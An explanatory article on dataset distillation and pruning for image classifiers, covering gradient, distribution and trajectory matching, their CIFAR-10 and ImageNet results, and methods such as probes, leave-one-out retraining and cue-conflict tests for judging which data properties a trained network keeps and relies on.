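# Which Properties of Training Data Survive When a Neural Network Is Trained on a Reduced Dataset

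## What is a reduced dataset and how is one made?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which engineers set by training the network on examples. A reduced dataset holds less than the original training set. It may have fewer examples, artificial examples in place of real ones, or less information in each example. Researchers make reduced datasets partly because training on millions of images takes time, memory and electricity. They also use them to study which parts of the data a network needs. If a network trained on the reduced set performs nearly as well as one trained on everything, the reduced set still contains enough for the task, and researchers can examine what it kept.

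### How a network learns from data

A neural network that recognises handwritten digits in small pictures takes in a list of pixel values and outputs a score for each of the ten digits. It computes these scores through layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the network's weights, or parameters, written together as $\theta$. A new network starts from random weights, called its initialisation, so its answers are no better than guesses.

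The loss, $\ell$, measures how wrong the answers are. It is high when the correct digit gets a low score and falls as that score rises. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta \ell$, is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

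$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell(x_t;\theta_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the batch of examples used at step $t$, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Ordinary training takes tens of thousands of these steps or more. Engineers then test the network on images it was not trained on, and the share it classifies correctly is its test accuracy.

The layers before the last one turn each image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer computes the class scores from them. Training changes these features so that images of the same class tend to have similar ones. The features are the network's learned representation of the image.

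### Three kinds of reduction

Researchers in this area often use two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 60,000 grey training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour training images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes including airplanes, cars and ships.

Subsampling, or data pruning, keeps only some of the original examples, chosen at random or by a score such as an image's distance from the centre of its class. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, kept 50 random images from each CIFAR-10 class. A small convolutional network (a standard design for images) trained on those 500 images reached 43.4% test accuracy, compared with 84.8% when trained on the full set.

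Dataset distillation, or condensation, builds new examples by optimisation. An algorithm adjusts the pixels of a few artificial images, which need not look real, until training on them has roughly the same effect as training on the full set. Zhao and colleagues raised the accuracy of the same network to 53.9% by replacing the 500 real images with 500 synthetic ones.

Input reduction keeps every example but removes part of its content. For instance, an experimenter might convert all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to greyscale, or cover the centre of each with a black square, and train on the result. The experimenter knows beforehand exactly what is missing. A distilled set is produced by an optimiser, so what it kept has to be worked out afterwards.

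### Why a reduced set counts as evidence

To test whether something in the training data is necessary, researchers can remove it, train a new network on what remains, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained on the full data. If accuracy holds, the removed material was not necessary to reach it, provided everything else stays in place. For example, colour and shape might each be enough to identify a fire engine. Removing either one would then leave accuracy intact without showing which of them the full-data model relies on.

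A reduced dataset can also be small enough to inspect, since ten images fit on a page and nobody can keep 50,000 in mind. In *Dataset Distillation*, which named the technique, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018) were motivated partly by the question of how much information a training set holds and how far it can be compressed. They contrasted their method with tools for visualising a trained network because they wanted to understand the training data itself. Later work returned to studying the network. *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) started from the observation that distilled images can train accurate classifiers, although it was unclear why they can and what the images represent.

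### Labels and images per class

A training example is an image with a label. A hard label gives one class a probability of 100% and every other class zero. A soft label can spread the probability over several classes. For example, a clumsily written 3 might be labeled 70% three, 20% eight and 10% five. Soft labels usually come from an already trained network, called the teacher.

*Dataset Distillation via Drifting* (Cazenavette, Quan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training with hard labels, training with soft labels that the teacher computes once for each image, and knowledge distillation, in which the teacher computes a new soft label at every step for the current cropped or flipped version of the image. The paper treats knowledge distillation more as a transfer from teacher to student than as training from scratch, because the teacher keeps supplying labels throughout training.

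An algorithm can also optimise the labels along with the pixels. In *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019), five images with learned soft labels train a digit classifier from a known initialisation to 91.56% accuracy on MNIST. This accuracy would be impossible with hard labels, because five images could then cover at most five of the ten digits.

Researchers state the size of a distilled image set in images per class. For CIFAR-10, the usual sizes are 1, 10 and 50 images per class, or 0.02%, 0.2% and 1% of the training set.

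### Back-propagating through training

The word "distillation" comes from a 2015 technique in which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a larger one. Wang and colleagues kept the network as it was and shrank the data. Their method builds on 2015 work by Dougal Maclaurin and colleagues on tuning hyperparameters, the settings engineers normally choose before training. It treats every pixel of every synthetic image as another setting to tune. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) describes a later version of the experiment, in which ten MNIST-sized images have 7,840 settings. Tuning one image per class for a simple linear classifier produced recognisable digits on MNIST and something close to average colours on CIFAR-10.

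A well-known 2018 method compressed MNIST's 60,000 training images to ten, one for each digit. Training on those ten images raised the accuracy of LeNet, a neural network, from 12.90% to 93.76% when it started from one particular set of random weights. Training on the full set gives about 99%. On CIFAR-10, training on 100 images raised the accuracy of a network with known initial weights from 8.82% to 54.03%, compared with about 80% for training on the full set.

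Write $\mathcal{T}$ for the real training set, $\mathcal{S}$ for the synthetic one and $\ell(\mathcal{T};\theta)$ for the average loss over a set. For a single training step the objective is

$$\min_{\mathcal{S},\,\tilde\eta}\; \ell\big(\mathcal{T};\;\theta_0-\tilde\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_0}\ell(\mathcal{S};\theta_0)\big)$$

The expression after the semicolon is an ordinary training step on the synthetic images, with a learning rate $\tilde\eta$ that the algorithm also tunes. The outer $\ell$ measures how well the resulting network does on real data. The algorithm runs as follows:

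1. Fill the synthetic images with random pixel values.
2. Take a network with initial weights $\theta_0$ and train it for one step on the synthetic images.
3. Measure the loss of the updated network on a batch of real images.
4. Compute, by the chain rule, how that loss would change with each synthetic pixel. The calculation runs backwards through the training step itself, which gives the method its name.
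5. Adjust the pixels and the learning rate to lower the loss, and return to step 2.

The objective rewards any pattern, recognisable or not, that lowers the trained network's loss on real data.

With a fixed initialisation, the images mostly look like noise. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the pixels encoding the particular starting weights as well as the dataset. To remove the dependence on those weights, they averaged the objective over many random initialisations. The images then began to show visible features of their classes, such as the outline of a ship, but accuracy fell. Previously unseen random networks trained on one hundred of these images reached 79.5% on MNIST and 36.8% on CIFAR-10.

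Their analysis of linear regression explains much of the drop. Let $\tilde d$ be the matrix of $M$ synthetic inputs with $D$ features each, and $\tilde t$ their targets. One step on the squared error gives

$$\theta_1=\Big(I-\tfrac{\tilde\eta}{M}\tilde d^{\top}\tilde d\Big)\theta_0+\tfrac{\tilde\eta}{M}\tilde d^{\top}\tilde t$$

The result is optimal for every starting point only if the term containing $\theta_0$ vanishes. This requires $\tilde d^{\top}\tilde d$ to have full rank, so there must be at least as many synthetic examples as features, $M \ge D$. For MNIST-sized inputs, $D$ is 784. If the starting point is known, one example is enough, because the step it produces is a multiple of its own input vector, which can be set equal to the difference between the desired weights and the starting weights. Such an example would encode the change in weights, and would mislead anyone who took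 it for a picture of the data. The ten-image result is therefore weaker evidence that MNIST is compressible than its fame suggests.

Comparisons in the same paper also suggest this. With random initialisations, training on the average of the real images of each digit gave 77.1% accuracy on MNIST. This is well within the spread of the result for distilled images, which varied by about 8 points from network to network. On CIFAR-10, distilled images were clearly better, giving 36.8% accuracy against 22.3% for average images.

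The distilled set also depends on the optimisation objective. Wang and colleagues used the same method with a different objective to produce images that made a well-trained classifier mistake one chosen category for another after a single training step on them.

One step is rarely enough, and the method extends to many steps by back-propagating through all of them. Yu, Liu and Wang, in *Dataset Distillation*, a 2023 review of the field, note that memory use then grows in proportion to the number of steps, which keeps the simulated training short. They also describe a way round the problem that replaces training with a formula. If only a final linear layer learns, and it learns by ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty on large weights), its best weights have an exact solution and the objective becomes

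$$\min_{\mathcal{S}}\;\big\|Y_t-K_{ts}\,(K_{ss}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,Y_s\big\|^2$$

where $Y_t$ and $Y_s$ are the real and synthetic labels, $K_{ts}$ holds the similarities between real and synthetic features, $K_{ss}$ those among the synthetic ones, and $\lambda$ is the penalty.

### Matching gradients

Zhao and colleagues avoided the long chain of steps by changing the target. They wanted a network trained on $\mathcal{S}$ to end with nearly the same weights as one trained on $\mathcal{T}$. Matching the final weights directly is difficult, because they may be far away with many poor solutions in between. So they tried to keep the two networks' weights close at every step. The weights did stay close in early experiments, so they simplified the method to use one network and compare the gradients from $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{T}$ at its current weights.

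$$\min_{\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\mathcal{S};\theta_t),\;\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\mathcal{T};\theta_t)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}$ is an average over random initialisations. The distance $D$ is the sum, over every output unit in every layer, of one minus the cosine of the angle between that unit's real and synthetic gradients, so it depends only on their directions. The algorithm initialises a network at random, draws a batch of real and a batch of synthetic images from one class, computes the gradient on each batch, and adjusts the synthetic pixels to reduce $D$. After doing this for every class, it trains the network a little on the synthetic set and repeats. *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) gives the rationale that if the gradients match, gradient-based training follows the same path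 on both sets.

With one image per class on MNIST, this method reached 91.7% accuracy on randomly initialised networks, and the images look like prototypes of the ten digits. A random real image per class gave 64.9%, while the real image closest to the centre of each class gave 89.2%, so most of the gain on MNIST comes from having a typical digit, real or synthetic. On CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, the synthetic set had a larger advantage, with 44.9% compared with 31.6% for real images near the class centres and 26.0% for random ones.

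Gradient matching trains synthetic images to produce gradients in the same direction as those of the real examples, and badly classified examples produce the largest gradients. *CAFE* (2022) treats this as a defect. Late in training, most examples contribute almost no gradient, so a few hard or mislabelled ones dominate, and the synthetic images may reflect those more than easy, representative examples.

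An experiment by Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distill Gold from Massive Ores*, fits that criticism. Before distilling CIFAR-10 to one image per class by gradient matching, they discarded the real examples with the highest loss. They could remove over 99.9% of the data without lowering the result, compared with 90% when they removed examples at random. The 0.04% they found sufficient is about 20 images, or two per class. A one-image-per-class set made this way evidently holds very little, and what it holds can come from a handful of easy examples. However, they needed a network trained on the full set to find those examples, so the other 49,980 images contributed to the choice.

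### Matching feature distributions

Both methods so far alternate between updating a network and updating images, and the cost is considerable. Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, put it at 15 hours on a graphics processor to learn 500 CIFAR-10 images with the best gradient-matching method of the day. Their alternative involves no network training at all:

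$$\min_{\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\vartheta}\;\sum_{c}\Big\|\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_c|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{T}_c}\psi_\vartheta(x)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_c|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}_c}\psi_\vartheta(s)\Big\|^2$$

$\psi_\vartheta$ is a network with random weights $\vartheta$ that turns an image into features, and $\mathcal{T}_c$ and $\mathcal{S}_c$ are the real and synthetic images of class $c$. At each iteration the algorithm draws a new random network. For each class, it takes a batch of real and a batch of synthetic images, applies the same random crops or rotations to both, passes them through the network, and averages the features of each batch. It then adjusts the synthetic pixels to bring the averages closer together. To explain why untrained networks are useful here, Zhao and Bilen cite earlier findings that random networks roughly preserve distances between images, and they argue that many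 weak descriptions together make a full one. The method ran about 45 times faster, cutting 15 hours to about 20 minutes.

Distribution matching tries to give each class in the reduced dataset the same average features as in the original. *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation* (2026) points out that most such methods compare only means and so capture only first-order differences. Variances and correlations can still differ between the two datasets. For example, if a feature measured only brightness, a class of half black and half white cats would have the same mean as a class of grey ones.

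Matching means and matching gradients are closer relatives than they look. Suppose the last layer is linear and the loss is the squared error. For an example $x$ of class $c$, the gradient for the weights of output $k$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$\big(p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=c]\big)\,\psi(x)$$

where $p_k$ is the network's score for class $k$ and the bracket $\mathbf{1}[k=c]$ equals 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The gradient is the feature vector multiplied by the prediction error. In a freshly initialised network the errors are nearly the same for all examples of a class, so the average gradient is simply a multiple of the average feature vector, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the two objectives then approximately coincide. They part as the network learns, because well-classified examples drop out of the gradient and keep their full share in the mean.

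Gradient matching and plain feature matching also differ beyond the last layer. According to *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization* (2022), gradients in convolutional layers are averages of local features weighted by saliency, or how strongly each spot in the image affects the loss. The paper conjectures that this is why gradient matching gives better training sets. *Understanding Dataset Distillation via Spectral Filtering* (2025) describes each objective as a filter applied to the correlations between features and labels. It nonetheless classifies both matching mean features and matching gradients as low-frequency methods, while other methods match high frequencies.

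### Matching training trajectories

Gradient matching checks one step at a time, and small mismatches can add up when a network later trains on the synthetic images for many steps. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, confirmed this accumulation experimentally and compared longer stretches instead. They first trained many networks on the real data and saved the weights after every pass through the training set. Each saved sequence $\theta^*_0,\theta^*_1,\dots$ is an expert trajectory. The objective is

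$$\min_{\mathcal{S}}\;\frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+N}-\theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta^*_t-\theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}$$

To compute the loss, the algorithm picks a random point $\theta^*_t$ on an expert trajectory and starts a student network from those weights. The student takes $N$ training steps on the synthetic images and arrives at $\hat\theta_{t+N}$. The numerator is the squared distance between $\hat\theta_{t+N}$ and the weights $\theta^*_{t+M}$ that the expert reached after many more steps on real data. The denominator is the squared distance between the expert's weights at $t$ and $t+M$, which keeps the signal strong late in training, when the weights hardly move. The algorithm then back-propagates through the student's $N$ steps and adjusts the pixels of the synthetic images.

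This objective favors patterns that, over many steps, move the weights to where real data would have moved them. The patterns it favors depend on which stretch of training supplies the targets. Cazenavette and colleagues set an upper limit on $t$ because late stretches are less informative. In *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (2023), early stretches work best for very small sets, and late ones help as the number of images per class grows.

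During distillation, the student always starts from an expert's weights, but a network that later trains on the distilled set has to continue from the weights its own earlier steps produced. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes a remedy for this mismatch, Flat Trajectory Distillation, which favours expert paths through regions where small errors in the weights do little harm.

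The following test accuracies on CIFAR-10 all come from the same type of small convolutional network.

| Training set | 10 images per class | 50 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 26.0% | 43.4% |
| Gradient matching | 44.9% | 53.9% |
| Distribution matching | 48.9% | 63.0% |
| Trajectory matching | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| Full training set (50,000 images) | 84.8% | 84.8% |

The objectives do not account for all of these differences. Distribution matching used random crops and rotations that the first version of gradient matching lacked. With them, gradient matching reaches 52.1% at ten images per class and overtakes distribution matching. Trajectory matching leads by too much for this to explain, though its result at ten images per class also benefited from preprocessing that removes correlations between pixels. Even so, a network trained on 500 images scores 13 points lower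 than one trained on the full set.

*Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi, 2026) gives a theoretical account of what information might survive. It studies two-layer networks on tasks where the answer depends on only $r$ directions in a $d$-dimensional input. It proves that distillation encodes those directions in the synthetic data, and that storage of order $r^2d+L$ suffices for good generalisation, where $L$ is the width of the network. This bound does not depend on the number of original training examples. Image classification may not depend on so few directions, so the result may not apply to it.

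### From small images to ImageNet

Researchers still group methods by the four objectives, and *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* (2025) uses the same division for methods that distil text. Researchers developed newer methods to handle large datasets. Matching gradients or trajectories takes too much computation on ImageNet-1k, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, while early distribution matching was feasible there but performed poorly.

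One response, which *SAS* (2026) calls decoupled, separates the stages. In the best-known version, engineers first train a classifier on the real data. They then optimise images until the classifier confidently assigns each one to its intended class and its internal statistics on the images match those from the real data. Finally, they use a teacher model to produce soft labels. Generative methods instead get the images from a model that already produces realistic pictures.

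In 2026 Cazenavette and colleagues returned to matching distributions with a method they call drifting. It pulls each synthetic image towards the real images of its class and pushes it away from the other synthetic ones, with distances measured in the features of a pre-trained network. The repulsion spreads the images across the class, which addresses the weakness of matching means. On ImageNet-1k, with ten images per class and hard labels, a standard network trained on images drifted from random noise reached 27.0% accuracy, against 11.7% for the best earlier method that also started from noise.

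## How can one test which properties survived?

Researchers who report that a property survived a reduction may be claiming presence, sufficiency, or reliance. Presence means the reduced data still contain the property. Sufficiency means a network trained on data with only that property performs the task. Reliance means that changing the property in a particular trained network's input changes that network's output.

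It is sometimes easy to check whether a property is still present, for instance by counting the images of cows on beaches in a pruned dataset. In a distilled dataset, though, a property may be encoded in pixel patterns that no person recognises. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on what neuroscience and computer science mean by representation, points out that whether information is in a usable format always depends on the abilities of whatever decodes it. For example, an encrypted copy of CIFAR-10 would hold all the information in the original, but an ordinary convolutional network trained on it would learn almost nothing that generalised to new images.

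### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes of animal, and each image has two cues to the class, the animal's shape and the background. Shape matches the label in 95% of images and background in 90%, and within each class the two cues' mismatches are independent.

An ideal classifier that sees both cues follows the shape whenever they disagree, so it is right 95% of the time. Erasing the background does not lower its accuracy, and erasing the shape lowers it only to 90%. Each property alone is therefore enough for good performance and, as with the fire engine's colour and shape, neither result shows which one the full-data model uses.

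An experimenter can test this by building images in which the background matches the label only 10% of the time, while the shape still matches it 95% of the time. Four possible networks would score as follows.

| What the network does | Ordinary test images | Background matches in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Follows shape | 95% | 95% |
| Follows background | 90% | 10% |
| Follows shape on a random fifth of images, background on the rest | 91% | 27% |
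| Follows shape but misreads it in 4.4% of images | 91% | 91% |

The two networks that score 91% on ordinary images look equally good there and are 64 points apart on the altered ones.

Accuracy also misses part of what the background contributes, because the background changes the ideal classifier's confidence without changing which class it chooses. Shape gives odds of 19 to 1 for a class, and background gives odds of 9 to 1. The cues are independent, so their odds multiply, giving 171 to 1 when they agree and 19 to 9 when they disagree. The ideal classifier can therefore be 99.4% confident when the cues agree, but only 68% confident when they disagree. With the background erased, its confidence is 95% on every image.

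Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used real photographs to test both sufficiency and reliance. They sorted ImageNet images into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and separated each object from its background. Networks trained on backgrounds alone scored about 40–50% on the ordinary test images, where guessing would give 11%, so backgrounds are partly sufficient for classification.

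Xiao and colleagues measured how much networks rely on backgrounds by pasting each object onto a background from another image, either of the same class or of a random one. Both versions have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy should come from the background's class. Accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower with random backgrounds for networks trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained only on the nine classes. ResNet-50, a standard design, lost 6.0 points after training on ImageNet and 14.3 after training on the nine classes. Both training sets included backgrounds, and Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the network relied on them so much less after training on ImageNet.

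### Six tests

| Test | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| Train on the reduced data, test on full data by subgroup | Sufficiency of what remains, for each subgroup |
| Train on the full data, test on the reduced data | Presence of patterns that the full-data model can use |
| Compare individual predictions with those of equally accurate controls | Similar reliance in two networks |
| Retrain with one example left out | Presence of something useful in that example |
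| Probe the trained network | Presence of the property in the network's features |
| Test on inputs where two properties conflict | Reliance |

### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

Measuring accuracy separately for each subgroup reveals losses on small groups of images that average accuracy can hide. If a group makes up 1% of the test set and its accuracy drops from 90% to 40%, the average falls by only half a percentage point.

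With well-chosen groups, this test can also show which cue a network relies on. In the worked example, the experimenter could split ordinary test images by whether the background matches the label. A network that follows the background scores 100% on the matching group and 0% on the other, while one that follows shape scores 95% on both. This requires no artificial images, but the test set must contain enough images where the cues disagree. The result applies only to the network tested. A reduced-data model may have learned to follow the background because the reduction damaged the shapes, so the experimenter must test the full-data model separately.

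One can also test in the reverse direction, by showing the reduced data to a model trained on the full dataset. When Yang and colleagues did this with distilled CIFAR-10 images, networks trained on real images classified most of them correctly. The distilled images must therefore contain patterns these networks can use to tell the classes apart, even where people see only coloured noise.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the reduction may have removed information or only made the images unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity can account for much of the drop. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with a constant. A network trained on intact images had 0.5% accuracy on the altered ones, while networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%.

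### Comparing individual predictions

Two networks with the same accuracy may fail on different images, and the pattern of failures can indicate what each network relies on. A network that relies on the background fails on the images whose backgrounds suggest the wrong class. If a network trained on the reduced dataset fails on the same images, it probably relies on the background too.

Some overlap arises by chance, and more of it when both networks are accurate. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

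$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of test images on which the networks are both right or both wrong, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. If two networks are each 90% accurate, independent errors would give 82% agreement, so an observed agreement of 91% makes $\kappa$ equal to 0.5.

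Reduced-data models are usually much less accurate than full-data ones, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that a difference in accuracy limits how high $\kappa$ can go. For example, the CIFAR-10 network trained on the full set scored 84.8%, and the one trained on 500 gradient-matched images scored 53.9%. Even if the weaker network failed on every image that the stronger one got wrong, $\kappa$ would be only 0.35. A low value would then reflect the accuracy gap as much as any difference in what the networks learned. Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing controls within one percentage point of the distilled-data model's accuracy.

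Agreement between two networks does not by itself show which property they share. Both may fail on the same test images because those images are blurred or mislabeled, so the comparison needs control networks with known tendencies.

### Leaving one example out

To find out what a single example contributes, a researcher can train one network on the reduced set $\mathcal{S}$ and another on the same set without example $z$, then compare their losses on a test image $x$:

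$$I(z,x)=\ell\big(x;\theta_{\mathcal{S}\setminus z}\big)-\ell\big(x;\theta_{\mathcal{S}}\big)$$

A positive value means that the example helped. If removing one car image mostly harms the classification of yellow cars, the image probably contains information specific to yellow cars.

Random variation between training runs can be larger than the effect of one example, so each comparison needs many repeats. This takes a lot of compute for a distilled set of 500 images and is infeasible for the original 50,000. Yang and colleagues instead used influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

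Removal tests can also mislead when examples are redundant. If two examples are near-copies, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both would hurt performance. A set with one image per class has the opposite problem. Removing an image removes the whole class, so the test cannot separate the effect of the image's content from that of its label.

### Probing the trained network

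A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's features while leaving the network unchanged. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the features. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying network internals, high probe accuracy shows that the features contain the information. Low accuracy means either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

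A probe's high accuracy does not show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A comparison set of the same size had mixed tenses. Guessing the tense of new sentences would give 50% accuracy. A probe reached 82.79% on the network trained only on past-tense sentences, and 82.93% on a network of the same design trained on mixed tenses.

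Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which already encoded a good deal about each word from earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started a similar network from random vectors, probe accuracy fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. Anyone who probes a model trained on reduced data therefore has to check what it already encoded before that training.

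### Does a network use what a probe can find?

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied this question with synthetic data in which they controlled how well each property predicted the label. In one set of experiments, each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify one property, then used linear probes to look for all three.

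In an untrained AlexNet, a probe could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Shape was harder to decode, and texture was the hardest. Training a network to classify one property made that property easier to decode, unless accuracy was already at the maximum. It made the other two harder to decode, but a probe could still decode both with accuracy above the chance level of 14.3%.

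Hermann and Lampinen then made shape and colour both predict the label perfectly. The trained AlexNet encoded colour almost perfectly, but in some layers shape became harder to decode than before training. The network therefore lost part of the information about shape even though shape alone was sufficient for the task. When shape and texture were the two perfect predictors, the network favoured shape. In both cases it favoured the property that was easier to decode before training.

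A separate experiment directly measured how much a network relied on each of two features. The inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. The "easy" feature, which a single linear layer could extract, depended on the first 16 entries. The "hard" feature, in the other 16, was an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two entries is 1. Hermann and Lampinen made the hard feature match the label 90% of the time and varied the easy feature's match between 50% and 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples. To measure its reliance on one feature, they tested it on data where the other feature no longer predicted the label.

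The network preferred the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time. The ideal classifier in the worked example would never do this, because it always follows the more reliable cue. Knowing how well each property predicts the label is therefore not enough to determine which one a real network will follow.

The probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it had no relation to the label. They could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and more powerful nonlinear probes did little better. Successful decoding was therefore good evidence that the network used a feature only in the case of the hard feature.

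Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition between features by training networks to output an easy and a hard feature separately, so the networks had to compute both. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. A four-layer network learned to compute both with perfect accuracy on new data.

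They then measured how much of the variation in the layer before the output each feature explained:

$$R_f^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W_f f(x)-\phi(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(x)\|^2}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature's value for input $x$, $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activity minus its average, and $W_f$ gives the best linear prediction of that activity from the feature. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reports a result of over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one.

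The weak signal mattered at least as much to the network's answers. By shifting the layer's activity along the direction for the hard feature, the researchers could flip the network's answer about that feature on every input without changing its answers about the easy one. This took a smaller shift than flipping the answers about the easy feature. But an analysis of only the strongest patterns of activity would have missed the weak signal. When the researchers kept only the two strongest directions, the network was still perfect on the easy feature but did no better than chance on the hard one.

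A feature's frequency in the training data has a similar effect. Features present in 10% of examples explained less of the variation than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for both. Pruning a dataset changes these frequencies, so it could change how strongly a network represents a property without changing how well the network uses that property.

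These biases are common but not universal. ResNets trained on pictures of single objects represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour first. Networks trained with Adam, a common optimiser, slightly favoured the hard feature when the researchers added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The networks were also small, and the data were artificial.

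A later paper, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), found the same mismatch in image networks that had learned to count objects. Researchers copied internal activity from a network's run on one image into its run on another. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network corresponding to the objects, but replacing the activity there didn't change the answer. In middle layers, replacing the activity of those parts flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count.

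Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested the language model Gemma-2-9B as it judged statements true or false after being told to answer wrongly. They started from a probe for truth and split the model's internal activity into 16,384 components. They ranked the components by how heavily the probe weighted them, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's answer. The top 100 on each list had only 12 in common. Removing components that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When they ranked components on half the statements and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for components high on both lists and 8.5% for those high only for the probe, so the second group also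 has some effect on the answers.

Interventions like these give much better evidence than probing does that a network relies on a property. But as Lampinen and colleagues note, researchers usually choose their intervention targets using the same tools that favour strong signals. A successful intervention confirms that one property matters but doesn't show whether others do too.

### Making two properties conflict

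The best-known conflict test comes from a 2019 study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with elephant skin, and recorded how networks and people classified them. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified the images by texture, while people mostly used shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found faults in both the images and the scoring. The usual score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. A network that picks the shape's class on 8% of images and the texture's class on 2% therefore gets the same score as one that picks them on 80% and 20%, although the second responds far more to both cues. The usual procedure also considers only a few preselected classes. When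 Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all their classes, the networks named the shape's class on 4% of the images, the texture's on 21%, and neither on the rest.

A conflict test also measures which cue a network follows when two conflict, but shape and texture rarely conflict in ordinary images. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, while people kept 76% on the shuffled images. Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape.

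However, smoothing and shuffling may do unequal damage. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to put such changes on a common scale. They described each image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how much a change reduced the separation between classes. When blurring and warping did equal damage by this measure, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

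Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, which avoids the artificial edges between shuffled pieces, and this change may explain more of the reversal than the common scale does. Even before they matched the damage, four of the five networks did worse on blurred images than on warped ones. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blurring and 72% under warping. Much of the disagreement about shape and texture thus seems to come from how experimenters removed shape.

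## What do distilled images keep from the full dataset?

Distilled images give few visual clues to what information the optimiser kept. Yang and colleagues concluded from several kinds of evidence that distilled images hold roughly what a network learns early in training on the full dataset. They also found that a single distilled image can carry information more specific than its class, for instance about yellow cars or parked planes.

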